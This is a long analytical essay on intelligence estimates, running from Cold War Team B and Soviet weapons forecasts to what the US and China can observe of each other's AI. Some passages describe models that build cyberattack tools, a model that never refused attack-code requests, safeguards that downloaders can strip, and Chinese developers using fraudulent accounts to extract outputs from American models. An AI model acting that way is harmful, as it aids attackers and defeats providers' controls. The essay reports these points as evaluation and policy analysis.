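In August 1975 George Anderson, chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, wrote to President Gerald Ford about the intelligence estimates. The Senate Intelligence Committee later explained that the board believed the estimates had been underrating Soviet progress. William Colby, then CIA director, refused to let outsiders write a competing estimate, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. Three panels of outside experts received the same secret evidence as the government's analysts. The best known, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet objectives and is what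 people now usually mean by Team B.

The panel was to determine "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious than the official estimates implied, according to the extract in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025). Nobody asked for a second panel to examine the case that they were less ambitious. Several people who wanted the exercise were also campaigning against arms control agreements with Moscow.

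Team B concluded that Soviet leaders might well expect to gain military superiority within ten years and use it to challenge the West directly. Garthoff finds that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong, and that the errors always overstated the danger. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had 235. Team B also overrated the accuracy of the newest Soviet missiles and forecast a mobile missile defence system that the Soviet Union never fielded. It argued that the needs of the civilian economy were not holding back Soviet weapons programmes, although Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending.

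American intelligence had found no sign that the Soviets had a new way to detect submarines without listening for them. Team B considered this lack of evidence ominous, much as the Strategic Air Command had when it suspected that monasteries and barn silos hid Soviet missiles.

Pipes still maintained that Team B had been right about the main question, whether Soviet strategy for nuclear war differed from American strategy. The political scientist Richard Betts offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Hardly anyone disputed that Soviet military plans were offensive and aimed to win a war if one came, but Soviet political leaders wanted to avoid nuclear war at almost any cost. Team B took the plans as evidence of what the leaders wanted. Garthoff had long held the more reassuring view of Soviet aims, so he is not a neutral judge of that dispute, but his views don't affect the bomber count.

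The alarm continued after the Team B exercise ended. In the late 1970s, Americans who debated the strategic balance often assumed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90% of American land-based missiles with as few as 210 of its own 1,400, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). That calculation depended on the accuracy of Soviet missiles, which Team B had overestimated.

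### The CIA marks its own work

In February 1976, months before Team B started, Robert Hewitt and two colleagues finished a secret review of the official estimates from 1966 to 1975. Garthoff included it in the documents published with his study. Hewitt and his colleagues found that the agencies had a good record of detecting new weapons soon after testing began and working out their main features. The agencies' worst failure, which Wohlstetter had described, was not foreseeing how large the Soviet missile force would become or how determined Soviet leaders were to build it.

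The agencies had made the opposite mistake about missile defences. They expected the Soviet Union to build many more outside Moscow, partly because it had previously deployed expensive systems that did not work well. Some forecasts were as high as 7,000 interceptor launchers. The Soviet Union built no network on that scale, and in 1972 it signed a treaty that severely limited such defences.

In one forecast of the threat to American missiles in their silos, the agencies expected Soviet missiles to become accurate sooner than they did, but underestimated how much weight those missiles could carry and how many warheads they would have.

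A 1989 CIA review found that every estimate issued from 1974 to 1986 had substantially exaggerated how fast the Soviet Union would replace its old weapons with new ones. In 1975 the agencies forecast that it would replace more than 90% of its missiles and bombers within ten years, but it replaced less than 60%. The agencies' forecasts of modernisation were therefore already too high when Team B accused them of complacency in 1976, though nobody could know this at the time because the forecasts covered ten years.

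### Do estimates swing because analysts overcorrect?

Estimates of a secretive rival often alternate between too low and too high. Within a year of the surprise Soviet nuclear test in 1949, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 atomic bombs, though Garthoff writes that it had no stockpile of ready weapons in 1950. Before Sputnik, official forecasts that the first Soviet intercontinental missiles would be ready in 1960–61 were close to the truth. After Sputnik, the agencies changed the date to 1958 or 1959 in what Garthoff calls a "somewhat panicked reaction". They then forecast too few missiles in the 1960s and too much modernisation in the 1970s. In Iraq, analysts missed a real nuclear programme and later believed in one that no longer existed.

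The evidence that analysts overcorrected after a surprise is strong for only some of these swings. The 1989 reviewers found that analysts had used the rapid Soviet missile build-up of the late 1960s as a guide to later deployment. The Soviet Union never approached that pace again. Analysts found it easier to discount the lack of evidence in Iraq because they remembered its past success at concealment.

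The low forecasts of the 1960s fit the pattern less well. Embarrassment over the missile gap may have made analysts cautious, but the reason Garthoff documents is their belief that Moscow would be content with a modest force. Moscow also built only a handful of its first intercontinental missile and then large numbers of later ones, so analysts who extended the recent trend would have forecast too many missiles in 1959 and too few in 1964 even without overcorrecting.

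### What the cases can prove

The main American estimates of closed rivals were too high in four cases and too low in four. The overestimates were the bomber gap, the missile gap, the German bomb and Iraq in 2003. The underestimates were the first Soviet bomb, Soviet missiles in the 1960s, the Soviet biological programme and Iraq before 1991. Garthoff thinks that analysts leaned towards the worst plausible case because an underestimate might bring disaster, while an overestimate would only waste money. But this tendency can hardly have outweighed their other assumptions, since they underestimated Soviet missiles for most of the 1960s.

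Secrecy therefore seems mainly to make estimates of a rival less accurate. Whether they are too high or too low depends more on what analysts already believe about the rival. When analysts feared a programme, they tended to overestimate what was hidden, as with the missile gap and Iraq in 2003. When they thought a rival was backward or had modest aims, or were looking for the wrong equipment, they missed capabilities.

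However, eight cases are too few to rule out a moderate upward bias. If 70% of serious errors about closed states were overestimates, a random sample of eight would still contain four or fewer overestimates about 19% of the time. These eight are also not a random sample, since they are all famous.

Longer series of forecasts provide less evidence than their length suggests. The 1989 reviewers examined forecasts for 17 Soviet weapon systems and found that the agencies had predicted the correct date for six, too early a date for ten and too late a date for one. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be early or late, a split that uneven would happen about 1% of the time. But the same agencies made these errors using many of the same assumptions, including a mistaken view of Soviet military requirements, so the ten early forecasts are closer to one repeated mistake than to ten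 separate ones.

Deciding what counts as an error is also hard. In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, Abbot Smith, deputy chairman of the board that oversaw the estimates, wrote that his answer to questions about their accuracy was "usually vague and unconvincing". According to Marchio's *How good is your batting average?* (2016), the early reviews that officials called post-mortems aimed to find the most significant gaps in officials' knowledge, so they did not produce an accuracy score either.

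Historians are also more likely to learn of overestimates than of underestimates. An overestimate usually becomes clear when the predicted weapons fail to appear or an invading army finds nothing, but nobody may ever discover that a hidden programme was underestimated. Without the Gulf War and Pasechnik's defection, historians might still believe that estimates of Iraq's nuclear work and the Soviet biological programme were accurate. The true share of underestimates is therefore probably higher than the known cases suggest, though nobody can say by how much.

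## What can the United States and China now see of each other's AI?

American analysts can learn a good deal about Chinese military AI from notices that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has posted online to attract suppliers. By contrast, they learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after one of its directors defected. The United States still publishes far more about its military spending than China does. But most leading Chinese developers let anyone download their AI models, while American companies usually don't, so Chinese models are often easier to examine.

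### The Pentagon's AI budget

In April 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for the 2027 financial year. Officials briefed reporters on the request on 21 April (DefenseScoop, 2026). The request includes $58.5 billion for AI and for linking the sensors and commanders of the different armed services, according to the Department of War's *Overview* (2026), which anyone can download.

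| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| "AI Arsenal" of government-owned supercomputers and secure data centres | 46.0 |
| Putting existing AI into weapons, other systems and office work | 6.8 |
| Two systems that link sensors to commanders (Maven and the Joint Fires Network) | 2.3 |
| Research and development | 2.2 |
| Not itemised in the summary | 1.2 |

The headline total is uncertain because $46.0 billion of it, for the AI Arsenal, is outside the ordinary annual budget. The department assumed that Congress would provide it in a later bill, but in September the Congressional Research Service (2026) still described such money as a request. If Congress refused it, $12.5 billion would remain, so a foreign analyst who quoted the headline figure could overstate the programme almost fivefold. The military news site Defence Blog points out that the Pentagon's procurement tables also contain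 a $4.2 billion line for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", which had no money in the previous two years. If that line belongs to the AI Arsenal, as its name suggests, more than 90% of the Arsenal's money must be in other accounts.

The department also does not make clear what it counts as AI. It describes the $58.5 billion as money for AI and joint command systems on one page, and for AI alone on another. It lists a further $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, of which $39.2 billion also appears in a $53.6 billion drone programme. Adding all three totals would count the $39.2 billion twice, but leaving out the autonomous systems would miss some of the weapons in which AI matters most.

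Other AI spending is not listed as AI. For example, the cost of a fighter may include software that helps its pilot find targets. The AI Arsenal will serve the intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces, but those agencies publish only budget totals, so outsiders cannot tell how much of their own budgets they spend on AI.

The department is more direct about its aims. Its public description of the AI Arsenal begins with the words "To win the AI arms race", so Chinese officials can learn without spying that the Pentagon believes it is in a race.

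### Hearings, company accounts and satellite images

Other American sources are harder to read as a single policy. On 16 April 2026, the House committee on competition with China held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told members in published written testimony that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of work. A reader in Beijing could take either the title or the testimony as the American view, which is the kind of noise that Finel and Lord found in earlier crises.

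Companies spend much more on AI than the Pentagon does, and those that sell securities to the public have to disclose some of that spending. In a filing of 2 November 2026, the American developer Anthropic reported about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune. The commitments run over many years, so they can't be compared with an annual budget. But a foreign analyst can learn more from them than from any defence document about how much computing power American developers expect to have.

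Outsiders can also estimate the size of data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that works partly from satellite images, estimated in September 2026 that the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers. Satellites can photograph Chinese data centres just as well, but American sites are easier to study, mainly because analysts can compare the images with building permits, company statements and local news reports.

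### What the PLA asks for

Every March, China announces a single total for defence spending. For 2025 it was about 1.78 trillion yuan, or roughly $250 billion, with no separate figure for AI.

PLA units disclose much more when they want to buy something. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Units asked for tools to find American ships and submarines, to make and detect deepfakes, and to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. One unit wanted to test encryption methods, probably including one that the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013. This suggests an interest in reading old intercepted messages. Others wanted software to collect foreign news and social media posts and predict political events.

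The researchers were surprised by how specific the requests were. They think the PLA was trying to reach commercial companies that had never worked for the military. A military that wants technology from private firms has to tell them what it needs, and foreigners can read the same advertisements. The Soviet Union did not need to advertise for suppliers because it built its missiles in state design bureaus and factories.

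The requests show only part of what the PLA is doing, because they include no classified documents and no major weapons. Many offered small sums and allowed three to six months for the work, which suggests that units were experimenting. The researchers used a broad definition of AI that included virtual reality and smart manufacturing, and they did not count requests by military task because many were too vague or covered several tasks. American analysts therefore have plenty of detail about Chinese military AI but no total, while the Pentagon's overview gives Chinese analysts totals with much less detail.

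Some Chinese records also name the winners of contracts. These are better evidence than requests, because a supplier has at least agreed to provide something. An earlier study by CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Probasco and colleagues work, covered 338 organisations that had supplied AI-related goods and services to the PLA. Nearly three-quarters were firms that reported no state ownership, and those firms had won 764 contracts. The business-data company WireScreen analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government purchasing records from 2019 to 2025, and more than 540 of them named a particular model of AI chip. Some developers also publish accounts, including Zhipu and MiniMax, two of China's best-known AI companies, which listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

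China can close these sources quickly. Probasco and colleagues left out citations to individual requests, partly because the documents were no longer online. In April 2023 China's main academic database, CNKI, cut many foreign universities off from dissertations and conference papers. Analysts who copied the records in time can keep using them, but others will find it harder to check their work. Checking is important here because Probasco and colleagues translated the requests with an American language model and reviewed only some of the translations by hand.

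### From a tender to a working system

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees published *Beijing's AI Playbook*. Most of the report concerns American companies that use Chinese models, but the investigators also searched PLA purchasing records for the same models.

*China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), from the news agency IANS, describes PLA requests involving Chinese AI models. In a notice of 10 July, a PLA buyer specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed network where people practise attacking and defending computers. The model had to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for a command system that would use both DeepSeek and Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. In May it asked for comments on a project to run four Chinese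 model families on an internal network with no internet connection, where they would help to write software. As early as October 2024 it sought Zhipu's models for an office network.

A tender like this is good evidence of what a particular unit wanted on a particular date, and it shows which models the buyers thought were good enough. It does not show that anyone supplied the system, that it worked, or that soldiers learned to use it. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

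Even counting tenders is difficult. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a March 2025 notice from a military unit in Anhui Province, also for a cyber range using DeepSeek and with the same two phrases about attack and penetration. The 10 July notice may have been for a second system, or the PLA may have advertised again because the first attempt failed. Two successful purchases would suggest that the PLA was expanding its use of DeepSeek, while a failed one would suggest that it was having trouble.

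Reuters ran into a similar problem with a November 2024 PLA tender for robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives. Its reporters could not establish whether anyone had fulfilled the tender (Taipei Times, 2025). Chinese state media had published pictures of armed robot dogs in military drills, so the PLA clearly had some, but the pictures did not show whether the dogs could work together without a human operator, which was the part that needed AI.

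These notices are also a small share of purchasing. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period that named DeepSeek. The platform carrying them posts about 25,000 notices a day, or some 4.5 million in six months if it posts every day. Most of those have nothing to do with AI, so the share is weak evidence of how much the PLA values DeepSeek. But a foreign reader who sees only a selection of AI notices could easily think that the PLA buys little else.

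An invented example shows how far a count of tenders can be from a count of working systems. Suppose the PLA publishes 100 requests for AI systems. It awards contracts for 70% of them, half of the contractors deliver something that works, and units adopt 40% of the working systems:

100 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 14

An analyst who treated every request as a fielded system would have overestimated the number about sevenfold. But the PLA may have adopted ten systems that it never advertised, which would bring the true total to 24. The public record therefore includes requests that never led to fielded systems and may omit systems that were fielded, and an analyst who doesn't know the size of either error can't correct for them.

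The same caution applies to the American budget, which is also a list of what officials want to buy. But Congress votes on the American budget in public, and auditors and reporters later write about what happened to the money. The Chinese record usually ends with the request or the contract.

The House committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August, which no outsider could learn from a tender. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits showed a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. Their report also has a classified annex. The experiments on secrecy suggest that people give secret information more weight than public information, so readers may find the visits more convincing than the purchasing records, although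 the records are better evidence of what the PLA wanted to do.

### What military researchers publish

Chinese military scientists also write papers. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a July 2026 Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents. Sunny Cheung, a researcher at the Jamestown Foundation, had analysed more than 60 of the papers, and Reuters checked them and found about two dozen more cases.

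Most of the story concerns distillation, a common technique in which developers train a small model on a larger model's answers. The small model gains some of the larger one's abilities and needs much less computing power. According to the full text on the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline, researchers in PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, wanted AI that could handle sensitive source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. So they had GPT-3.5, from the American company OpenAI, write summaries of software code, and used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data for a system that monitors social media.

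This is direct evidence, from Chinese military researchers themselves, that they have used American models, but it is weaker evidence about what the PLA can do now. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and Claude 3 Haiku was a small model when it came out in 2024, so both were far behind the best American systems by the time of the Reuters story.

Some of the more than 80 papers and patents may not involve American models, so the total does not show how many times the PLA copied American AI. Reuters describes a 2024 paper from the National University of Defense Technology on shrinking an image-processing model to fit on a drone, and a study from the Academy of Military Sciences on recognising targets in simulated operations at sea. Both used distillation, but Reuters does not report that either distilled an American model.

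The exercise at sea was a simulation, and a paper about a drone does not mean that any squadron flies one. Still, a paper usually reveals more than a tender, because the researchers have built and tested something and have to explain how it works. By contrast, few Soviet weapons designers described their current work in public.

### Models that anyone can download

American analysts can learn most about Chinese AI from the models themselves. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, reports that most Chinese AI laboratories publish their models' code and weights (trained parameters). By March 2026, other developers had made more than 100,000 variants of the Chinese model Qwen. American companies mostly rely on closed models, with exceptions including the chip company Nvidia's open models. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) attributes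 this reliance partly to security and partly to the importance of AI for the US military.

An American laboratory that has a Chinese model's weights can run the model on its own computers and test it for as long as it likes. In September 2026, according to the House committees, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools without human help. It did so about as well as Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology called Zhipu's model the most capable open model for cyber operations so far. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) assessed the abilities and security flaws of systems from seven Chinese developers.

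This makes the procurement notices more useful. When a PLA unit asks for DeepSeek or Qwen by name, an American analyst can download a model from the same family and test what it can do. The analyst still can't see what military data the unit has added or how well its staff use the system.

The weights also reveal little about how a developer made the model. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that developers seldom publish their training data and code. The Trump administration has alleged that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was a product of distillation, which Moonshot has denied. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but that will not settle the dispute, because the weights contain no list of the data used to train them. For American officials, whether China can build such models without American help is therefore a question more like the old ones about Soviet programmes.

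Chinese analysts can study many American models too, but with more limited access. American companies sell access to closed models over the internet, so users see the answers but not the weights. Anthropic does not offer commercial access in China. The House committees write that federal investigators found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Developers who get access this way can measure how good a model is, but the company can cut off their accounts.

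Nobody outside a company can test a model it has not released. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of an error, according to Retraction Watch. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. Mathematicians in Beijing can check every published proof, but they cannot find out what else the model can do or whether it would be useful to a military planner.

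### Secrecy about American testing

The American government has also become more secretive about the strongest models. In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing them before release but did not publish it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, and Allen (2026) sets out its case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The administration then refused to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

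When the White House withheld all 30 of its AI framework records, the law required officials to list them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list, which covers 60 pages of records and includes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) had already reported some of that document's contents, including a statement that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Chinese analysts therefore know the document's title, date and length, and the gist of at least one provision, but not what the tests measure or which models failed them. Reporters and campaign groups in China have no comparable way to force their government to admit that a document exists.

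Secrets also leak out of China. In July 2026, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cited unnamed sources on meetings where Chinese officials and companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, discussed limiting foreign access to their best models. According to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026), China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October. The controls would cover models that contain restricted technology and run on computers abroad, but not access over the internet. Within a week, an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

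China may therefore go on approving open releases. If it stopped, foreigners could use the best Chinese models only over the internet, as they use most American ones. American analysts would still have the models they had already downloaded, but those would become less useful as evidence with each new generation.

### Which parts still resemble the Cold War

The table sorts this evidence by the five things an observer may want to estimate.

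| Estimate | American AI, seen from China | Chinese AI, seen from the United States | Does the Cold War pattern hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Itemised military request and company accounts, without secret programmes | One defence total, scattered contracts and some company accounts | Yes |
| Inputs | Satellite images, company filings, permits | Satellite images, chips named in purchasing records | Partly |
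| Tested capability | Released models over the internet, unreleased ones not at all | Most leading models, on the analyst's own computers | Mostly reversed |
| Deployed capability | Budgets, audits and press reports | Requests, research papers and pictures of drills | Yes |
| Intentions | Many public statements that conflict | Official plans, and requests written for suppliers | Partly |

The Cold War pattern is strongest for military AI, because the United States publishes its budgets and audits while China publishes little about what its military units have adopted. It is weakest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, because American laboratories often keep their work secret and Chinese officials have to guess what has not been released.

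By the autumn of 1961, American analysts could count Soviet launchers in satellite photographs, which ended the belief in a missile gap. Today they can examine many of the Chinese models that the PLA wants to use, but photographs won't show how many units use them or how well, and this is now the hardest thing to observe.

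## How accurate have American estimates of Chinese AI been?

Americans first underrated Chinese language-model laboratories and have since swung between complacency and alarm, while the measured gap between American and Chinese models has mostly stayed between four months and a little over a year. Anyone can now check American claims about most leading Chinese models, and testers in other countries do so within days or weeks of a release. Nobody outside China can yet say whether American estimates of the PLA's use of AI are too high or too low, because there is no reliable count of working systems to compare them with.

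### DeepSeek and the "Sputnik moment"

In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, thought the United States was two or three years ahead of China in AI. The German broadcaster DW says China had been up to five years behind.

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that few Americans had heard of, released R1, a reasoning model. The news wiped $1 trillion off American technology shares, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). The American investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment".

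R1 was a real achievement, as Sputnik had been, but it revealed a smaller change than the reaction suggested. On Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many tests, every leading model since 2023 has been American. Up to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by between four and 14 months, and by seven on average. Schmidt's estimate was therefore at least ten months too long. R1 scored 139, above Anthropic's best model of October 2024 (134) and slightly below o3-mini (141), which OpenAI released 11 days after R1. OpenAI had also announced a stronger model, o3, in December 2024, and it scored 147 when it became publicly available the following April.

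R1 surprised most investors and officials because they had not been paying attention, and secrecy had little to do with it. DeepSeek had published V3, the model on which it built R1, in late December 2024, and anyone could download it.

The argument then moved to cost and chips. In its technical paper on V3, DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours of training on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export rules. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

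2,788,000 × $2 ≈ $5.6 million

The $5.6 million reported in DeepSeek's paper covered one training run and left out the cost of earlier research and experiments. Many commentators compared it with the billions that American companies spend in total, which made DeepSeek look far more efficient than it was.

Others suspected that DeepSeek was hiding chips. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the American data company Scale AI, said he understood that it had about 50,000 H100s, a faster chip that the United States had barred from export to China. He offered no proof. His claim and DeepSeek's could both be true, since a company can own many chips and use a few of them for one run. Outsiders could not check this from the published model, because weights contain no record of the hardware used to train them.

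Analysts could still estimate how much computation the training took. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek's R1 at about 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a fifth of its estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. It labels the R1 estimate "confident", the GPT-4 estimate "likely" and its GPT-5 estimate "speculative". Outsiders therefore know more about the computation used to train the Chinese models than about that used to train the American ones.

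Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's V3 was not out of the ordinary. Developers had been cutting the cost of reaching a given level of ability several-fold each year, he reasoned, so somebody was bound to match a 2024 model cheaply in 2025. He judged V3 to be close to American models seven to ten months older. As a competitor, he had a motive to play the model down, but he also wanted tighter export controls, which gave him a motive to keep Washington worried. Epoch's average gap of seven months still supports his estimate.

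### How far behind are Chinese models now?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. In 2025 it found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in performance, security and even cost, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. That November it rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American ones. After tests in April 2026, it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

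GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (now called Z.ai) released on 16 June 2026, came closer. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model's overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cyber tasks, CAISI found it similar to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 a month later, on 16 July. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) opened with "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models in a test of front-end coding (the part of a website that users see) that ranks models by human preference. The Decoder gives the scores as 1,679 for Kimi K3, 1,631 for Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report called "China has caught up in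 frontier AI". According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Fedasiuk thought the model had overturned the conventional view that China was six to eight months behind.

Results on other tests were very different. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, Kimi K3 got about 39% right, while some American models came close to 90%. A week after the release, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had each model attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which they expected to take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 to step 11, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target when asked to write attack code for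 41 known flaws in the software that runs Google's Chrome browser, while the best American models did so in about 20 cases.

The testers called these results preliminary. They had run only a few cyber tests because of how Moonshot was hosting Kimi K3, so the results don't show how far behind the model was in general. Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, which only four released models had managed in earlier tests. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged that the model was at least four months behind overall, and most likely about six.

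By December the American lead had widened again. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that American companies held all of the top ten places in the rankings of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, which was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. In January the best Chinese model had been only four points behind.

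Some of that change comes from a new version of the test, in which Artificial Analysis gave more weight to unpublished questions and to long tasks where a model works as an agent. Both exposed weaknesses in the Chinese models. But the latest six points came from new American models. The gap grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

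### Why the size of the gap depends on the measure

Percentages make the gap look more precise than it is. In July, ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported an estimate of 6% from Bloomberg's research arm, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the year before. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. Artificial Analysis scores imply that the best Chinese model was about 21% behind only weeks later (46 points against 58) and about 28% behind in December. China can hardly have lost that much ground so quickly, so these numbers must come from different measures.

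The gap between two models' scores also depends on how hard the questions are. On one set of high-school competition problems, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 99.5%. On PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting programs in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. Anyone who saw only the easier test would conclude that the gap had closed.

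Measuring the gap in months avoids this difficulty but creates another, because scores jump when companies release new models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 notes that analysts can count from the American model just below the Chinese one, which makes the gap too long, or from the one just above, which makes it too short. The blogger prefers to fit smooth trend lines to both countries' scores.

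In Epoch's data, the estimated gap depends on which American model and date an analyst counts from. Alibaba's Qwen3 model of 25 July 2025 scored 145.3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 144.0 that March, and OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8 on its release in April. Qwen3 was four months behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and a little over three months behind o3's release. The gap is seven months if counted from December 2024, when OpenAI first announced o3.

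The gap also widens between strong Chinese releases. Three later Chinese models that autumn scored about the same as Qwen3, so by early December 2025 China was seven or eight months behind by the same method. An estimate made just after a strong Chinese release will therefore show a smaller gap than one made just before it.

### Do estimates agree once anyone can run the model?

They agree much better than they used to. In 2026 most informed American estimates fell between four and nine months, as the table shows.

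| Source, 2026 | Estimate of the gap |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, best open-weight models from any country | Four months behind closed models on average since January |
| UK AI Security Institute, reported by The Decoder | Open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten in early 2025 |
| Yusuf Mahmood, testifying to Congress, reported by AEI | About seven months |
| Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy | About six months |
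| Tarun Chhabra, who has the same job at Anthropic | Six to nine months |
| CNAS | Three to 12 months |

In August 1960, by contrast, American agencies' forecasts of how many missiles the Soviet Union would have in mid-1961 ranged from about 50 to 200, but it turned out to have four launchers.

Agreement among these people doesn't prove they are right, because several of them may be repeating the same few measurements. Mahmood, for example, gave seven months as the generally accepted figure, which is also Epoch's average. Still, anyone who doubts the measurements can download GLM-5.2 and test it, whereas senators could not inspect Soviet missiles.

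Testing also lets evaluators check boasts quickly. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI published its own assessment 22 days after the release, in which GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Zhipu could not have trained the model on PortBench because CAISI had never published the questions. By contrast, it took more than two years to discredit Nikita Khrushchev's claims about mass-produced missiles.

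CAISI works for the US government, which has reasons to find Chinese models inferior, but its team took some care to test fairly. They ran the downloaded weights on their own computers, used the settings Zhipu recommended and reproduced two of the company's published results. They also used Zhipu's own prompt for the mathematics tests, since scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. Outsiders can repeat the public tests but not PortBench, because its questions are kept secret to stop developers from training on them.

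The official comparison also overstates the advantage that American models would give a criminal. To measure the most those models can do, the testers switched off the outer safeguards that block dangerous requests, which ordinary users can't do. GLM-5.2 never refused a request in ten tests of writing attack code, and anyone who downloads it can remove the safeguards it has. In practice, American models may be no more useful to a criminal than GLM-5.2.

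Some disagreements will persist however many people run the models, including those over American models that nobody outside the company can test. A poster in the forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* put the gap at under two months, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 of April 2026 had slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.6 of February. A later comment used the same public scores but put the gap at about six months, arguing that Anthropic already had Mythos in February and had not released it.

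A second dispute is over how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. On a podcast transcribed in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Chhabra said that without distillation the American lead would be about 18 months, which would mean that copying has saved Chinese developers nine to 12 months. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees also concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. Baker thought Chinese developers would have very capable models anyway, because China has many talented researchers. Nobody can test these claims, because nobody knows what Zhipu or Moonshot would have built without learning from American models' answers.

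### Estimates of Chinese military AI

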